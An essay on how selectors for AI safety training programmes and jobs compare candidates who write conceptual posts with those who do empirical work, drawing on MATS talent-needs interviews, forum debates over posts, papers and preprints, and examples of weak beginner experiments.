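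A conceptual post can also take much less time to write than a paper. Issa Rice wrote a forum post on why people study agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents to which *Embedded Agency* belongs. Rice guessed that the writing took less than 20 hours, not counting reading and thinking done for another project. Turning the post into a paper took Rice a logged 89 hours, and the co-author, David Manheim, spent another 20 to 60. By these figures, the paper took at least five times as much writing time as the post. Manheim thought the added text, figures and citations improved the work, but that the scholarly style and the struggle with page margins did not.

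An empirical beginner needs more preparation before she has anything to write about. Under Nanda's plan, she spends up to a month on the basics before starting even a small project. A conceptual beginner also has a lot to read, but she can publish a decent argument about one narrow point before she has read everything else.

Conceptual posts are easier to inspect than well-documented experiments but harder to grade. A selector needs only knowledge of the subject and perhaps an hour to check a conceptual post, but she may end up disagreeing with the author about whether an assumption is plausible, and no test will settle it. An empirical post without code is impossible to check properly. If the code is available, a colleague may need an evening and a rented graphics card to check the result, but can establish whether a probe really gets 98.6% of squares right.

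Empirical results are hard to check, even for the people who produced them. Nanda, who has co-authored many empirical papers, wrote in 2025 that he was sure at least one of those from the previous year or two was substantially false.

### Two equally able pools

As an invented example, suppose 100 conceptual and 100 empirical candidates apply to the same programme, and ten in each pool are strong. Four of the strong conceptual candidates have a good post, but only two of the strong empirical ones do, because experimenters have less reason to write posts. Nine weak candidates in each pool also have a good post.

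| | Conceptual pool | Empirical pool |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates | 10 | 10 |
| Strong, with a good post | 4 | 2 |
| Weak, with a good post | 9 | 9 |
| Chance that someone with a good post is strong | 31% | 18% |
| Chance that someone without one is strong | 7% | 9% |

A selector who picks everyone with a good post gets twice as many strong conceptual candidates as strong empirical ones. Conceptual applicants will look better in any records she keeps, although the two pools are equally able. The last row also shows that the lack of a post is weaker evidence against an empirical candidate than against a conceptual one.

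Better documentation would solve only part of this. Suppose every empirical post linked to its code, and this let the selector rule out six of the nine weak authors. Two of the remaining five authors would be strong, or 40%, a higher share than in the conceptual pool. But she would still miss eight of the ten strong experimenters, because they never wrote a post. To find them she needs another kind of evidence, such as a coding test. If she tested the whole empirical pool, and eight strong and nine weak candidates passed, she would have eight strong people in a group of 17.

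Nobody seems to have counted how many strong conceptual and empirical candidates have posts, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than two to one.

### Whom safety teams want to hire

Finding more conceptual candidates would do little harm if employers needed more of them. In the winter and spring of 2024, staff at the training programme MATS held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others, and published the results as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They sorted researchers into three types.

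| Type | What they do | Examples | How to recognise one, according to MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Links theory and experiment through original ideas | Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Alex Turner | Conversations with several experts, usually over weeks |
| Iterator | Runs many experiments quickly and learns from each | Ethan Perez, Chris Olah, Neel Nanda | Papers, code contributions, timed coding tests |
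| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates | Most of MATS's own staff | Management experience |

Connectors are the closest match to conceptual candidates, but the match is imperfect because most connectors can also design and run experiments. Turner and Hubinger both came up in the 2019 argument about the Long-Term Future Fund as people with a visible online record, which fits the idea that posts help selectors notice this type. But Nanda, an iterator, is also a prolific writer.

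Technical organisations with fewer than ten staff and the safety teams at the largest AI companies mainly wanted iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first and iterators second. Academics also wanted iterators most, though they valued connectors more than the companies did. Even funders of independent researchers preferred proposals that built on a few promising lines of work to many speculative new ones. A co-author wrote in the comments that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. By contrast, the selector in the invented example finds two strong conceptual candidates for every strong empirical one.

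Small organisations rarely want a second connector because each usually exists to pursue its founder's idea. One interviewee said the field already had plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Many aspiring connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, and the staff concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced connectors. They also noted that people seem to gain status by presenting a complete theory of how advanced AI could go wrong. If forum readers reward such theories and selectors read the forums, newcomers have a reason to train for the scarcest jobs.

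Commenters raised good objections to these figures. One said that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. People who found new organisations don't appear in hiring plans, and the MATS staff agreed that they had deliberately said little about the need for founders. Another commenter expected each additional iterator on the same research topic to achieve less.

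A third, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, thought the types left out important people. That team most needed managers at the time, and it couldn't have produced one of its best-known papers without research engineers. These engineers build the tools that let others run experiments, and they are probably less likely to write posts than anyone else in the field. A selector could find some of them in the author contributions sections of papers.

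### What changed by the end of 2025

John Teichman repeated the exercise for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews that also covered policy work. Technical organisations still strongly preferred iterators, but most interviewees expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine work in experiments. They also expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years.

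Demand for amplifiers was also growing. About 18 months after the 2024 report, its co-author Ryan Kidd said on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that they were the "low hanging fruit" for programmes trying to develop the field. A clear summary of other people's research might show that somebody can communicate, but neither a conceptual nor an empirical post shows whether they can manage a team.

When a reader asked how well the predictions in the 2024 report had held up, Teichman said he hadn't formally checked, but the types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. Companies still wanted iterators, he said, but were looking for something more like a mix of iterator and connector, or at least an iterator with exceptional research taste. If he is right, posts may become more useful, because they show which questions a candidate chooses.

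His interviews also suggest that any writing counts for only so much. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they had to avoid bad hires. They relied most on having worked with a candidate directly, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, and found this far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Some thought that a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. If they are right, a single post is not enough to tell them apart either.

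### Posts or papers

Some people think that candidates of both kinds should write papers instead. In *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post from early 2023, the AI professor David Krueger described several conversations he'd had with alignment researchers outside universities. When he told them to publish at machine learning conferences, they replied that it was a lot of work and that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. When pressed, they said they didn't know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. He concluded that funders should make grants conditional on "legible outputs". He also suggested, cynically by his own account, that researchers who don't publish are safe from better-qualified people who might outdo them.

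Several readers disputed the cynical part, because anyone can read a forum post, while many journals charge for access. A researcher who had just moved from neuroscience to LessWrong thought forum comments did everything peer review does, but in public and much sooner.

The most detailed objection came from someone who worked on alignment full-time, with a focus on the brain, and hadn't written a peer-reviewed paper about it in two years. He thought that aiming for a machine learning conference would cut the actual research done on some projects by half or more, especially if it changed what people chose to work on. He preferred to write posts with neuroscientists in mind and email them directly. He believed far more of them knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on papers.

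Another participant, apparently Manheim, replied that this approach worked for someone unusually energetic who already had a PhD, and that an early-career researcher with no PhD would struggle to be taken seriously without a more legible record. He also thought that peer reviewers would quickly demolish a lot of forum work, either because the author had unknowingly repeated earlier work or because the idea was half-finished. Both points apply mainly to newcomers doing conceptual work, who are the most likely to have only posts to show.

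Conceptual posts can also fail to impress readers outside alignment research. One commenter had shown forum articles to people who worked in machine learning. Some assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author. Others said the article had too little connection to code or mathematics for them to judge, or even to call wrong. Krueger later told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Conceptual posts therefore give a candidate an advantage only with selectors who know what good conceptual work looks like.

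Commenters also discussed whether informal writing makes people less rigorous. One cited the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks amateurs often lose an early lead because they rely on conversation, personal connections and agreement within a small group of enthusiasts. Someone replied that Hanson's own blog posts had influenced many more people than his roughly 100 academic publications. Both could be right, since a post can be influential without being rigorous.

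### Preprints as a middle way

Preprints take less work than conference papers, but experienced authors disagree about how easy they are to publish. Manheim recommended starting with arXiv and said he'd had no trouble there, even without a university position. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, advised against putting anything on arXiv that had taken less than 300 hours and warned that most people's first project wouldn't be good enough.

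In 2022 arXiv twice rejected Nanda's post on grokking, the phenomenon where a small model memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. He first submitted a plain PDF, then a version converted to standard academic formatting. Nobody seems to have disputed the quality of the research.

The peer-review rule for position papers that arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) has since narrowed this route for conceptual authors. The library of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology quotes arXiv's reason, which is that language models have made papers quick and easy to write, especially ones that don't introduce new research results. A newcomer who has run an experiment has new results, so she can still turn her post into a preprint if she finds an endorser, whereas one with an argument may have to choose between a forum and a journal. Selectors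 should therefore expect to find conceptual candidates' best work in posts and more of the empirical candidates' best work in preprints. They will overlook some good candidates if they search only forums or only arXiv.

### Where empirical posts do well

Many strong posts are now empirical, including Karvonen's, and emergent misalignment was among the most discussed subjects on LessWrong in 2025. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, suits newcomers particularly well because they can run useful experiments on small models with little money. Nanda wants newcomers to this field to publish what they find, and thinks they overestimate how good a result has to be for a preprint or a workshop.

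Some interpretability projects are nearly pure work samples. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues released models with a secret word trained into them, and Nanda suggests that beginners try as many methods as possible to find it. A selector could train a model with a new secret, give it to every candidate for a weekend, and read what they wrote. Because she would know the secret, she could see which candidates found it, which missed it, and which were confident in a wrong answer.

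The tilt towards conceptual candidates is therefore weaker for interpretability than for work that needs a large computing cluster or a company's private code. Experimental posts can also go out of date faster. Nanda no longer recommends the kind of work he did on grokking, because researchers now know that small models trained on simple tasks can be understood. He also doubts more specific findings about these models would apply to real ones. A selector should judge an old post by what its author could have known at the time.

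### Experiments that mean nothing

An author can run code without finding anything out. Raymond Arnold, in *Raemon's Shortform*, reported that LessWrong was getting 10 to 20 new users a day who presented themselves as case studies in discovering an emergent process while talking to a chatbot. Their evidence was usually a conversation in which they had prompted the chatbot to act like an AI becoming aware. Arnold suspected that chatbots were recommending LessWrong as a place to post this.

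Arnold described a more serious group when a user asked him whether newcomers' technical posts were real work by mediocre researchers or mostly made up. He guessed that these people had possibly built and run the code they described, and were earnestly trying to join the field. But they tested their models by asking them simple questions in English that didn't really mean anything. He thought somebody should help them, first by telling them that their first round of work was "basically fake" and advising them on how to start again.

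One of Nanda's exercises for beginners shows what was probably missing. The beginner has a language model write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, runs them through a small model, and computes the average difference in its activations between the two sets. She then adds that difference to the small model's activations while it writes, and has another model rate how happy the results sound. If the difference represents happiness, the ratings should go up.

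Suppose a newcomer made a similar change to a model and then asked it, "Do you feel more aware now?" The model might say yes, but it might have said yes before the change too. The newcomer has no rating, nothing to compare the answer with, and no answer that would have shown he was wrong. Even if his code worked perfectly, the experiment would show poor judgment. Empirical posts therefore test research judgment as well as programming, and a selector can often see the failure without running anything, because the questions are in plain English.

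The user who had asked Arnold the question distinguished two kinds of beginner's mistake. A friend of his wanted to draw lines on images to fool an image classifier. The friend stored each line's width, length and angle in the format that machine learning programs use, and expected the program to improve them. But his code gave the program no way to work out how changing a line would change the image, so it couldn't improve anything. He had written something that looked like a machine learning script without understanding how one works.

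The user once tried to reproduce a paper on genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by making random changes and keeping the best. He understood the method, but his version kept failing because he didn't know some practical tricks that modern versions use. He needed only a working example to copy, whereas the friend needed a course. A selector could tell which kind of mistake a candidate had made by asking what they had expected to happen and why.

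In both cases the program visibly failed, so its author knew something was wrong. Someone with a faulty conceptual argument may never get that warning. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, has argued that people reason badly through long chains of abstract steps unless they regularly check them against reality. An author can build ten posts on a mistaken definition, and each will seem to confirm the last. Comments are the main safeguard, but they help only if the commenters don't share the mistake.

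Good conceptual judgment can also fail to produce a post. John Wentworth gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a popular idea for making AI safe. Alice learns why hers is so hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves into AI governance. Bob produces small but tangible results and feels he is making progress. Wentworth thinks Alice has shown better judgment, though a critic replied that he was far too confident that the ideas were hopeless. Selectors who relied on posts would probably choose Bob. They could reduce this problem by inviting candidates to describe an idea they gave up on and why.

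### What an empirical post should link to

An empirical candidate can make a post much more like a sample by letting readers inspect the work behind it. A selector should look for links to:

- the code, with a note of which parts a language model wrote;
- the exact model and data, so that somebody else can run the same experiment;
- all the prompts and answers behind the main result, including those that didn't fit;
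- the comparison that could have shown there was no effect, such as Karvonen's untrained model;
- a list of who did what, including who suggested the question.

The note about language models matters more than it used to. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it uncritically. Nanda advises authors who relied heavily on AI for an important experiment to rewrite the code by hand before publishing, in case the original has a silly bug. A candidate who has done this and can say what changed has given good evidence of care.

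The selector doesn't have to check everything herself. If she can't program, she can read 20 of the model's answers and decide whether she would have scored them as the author did. A colleague can run the code that produces the main number, then change one setting and see whether the result still holds. If the candidate's employer won't let any of the code be published, the selector can use a coding test or a reference instead.

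### When the tilt is justified

A selector hiring for a conceptual job has good reason to weigh posts heavily, because they resemble the work and no quick test could replace them. A few of the people MATS interviewed in 2024 thought intelligence or programming tests would identify good connectors, but the most common view was that this took weeks of conversation. One suggested interviewing every applicant who passed an initial screen. Posts help a selector decide whom to talk to, and the comments under them provide a small part of that conversation. The MATS staff also warned against giving too much weight to a connector's short-term output, so one weak post shouldn't rule out a candidate.

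Favouring conceptual candidates is hard to defend when a programme admits both kinds and uses posts as the first filter for everyone. The programme could compare conceptual candidates only with each other, and let empirical candidates send code, a preprint or a test result instead of a post. It should also decide how many of each kind it wants before reading anything, because otherwise its reliance on posts will determine the mix.

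If Teichman's interviewees are right about the next few years, more employers will want people who can do both conceptual and empirical work. A selector could look for posts in which an argument led the author to run an experiment, and could give a theorist who has never run one a weekend to try it on a small model.
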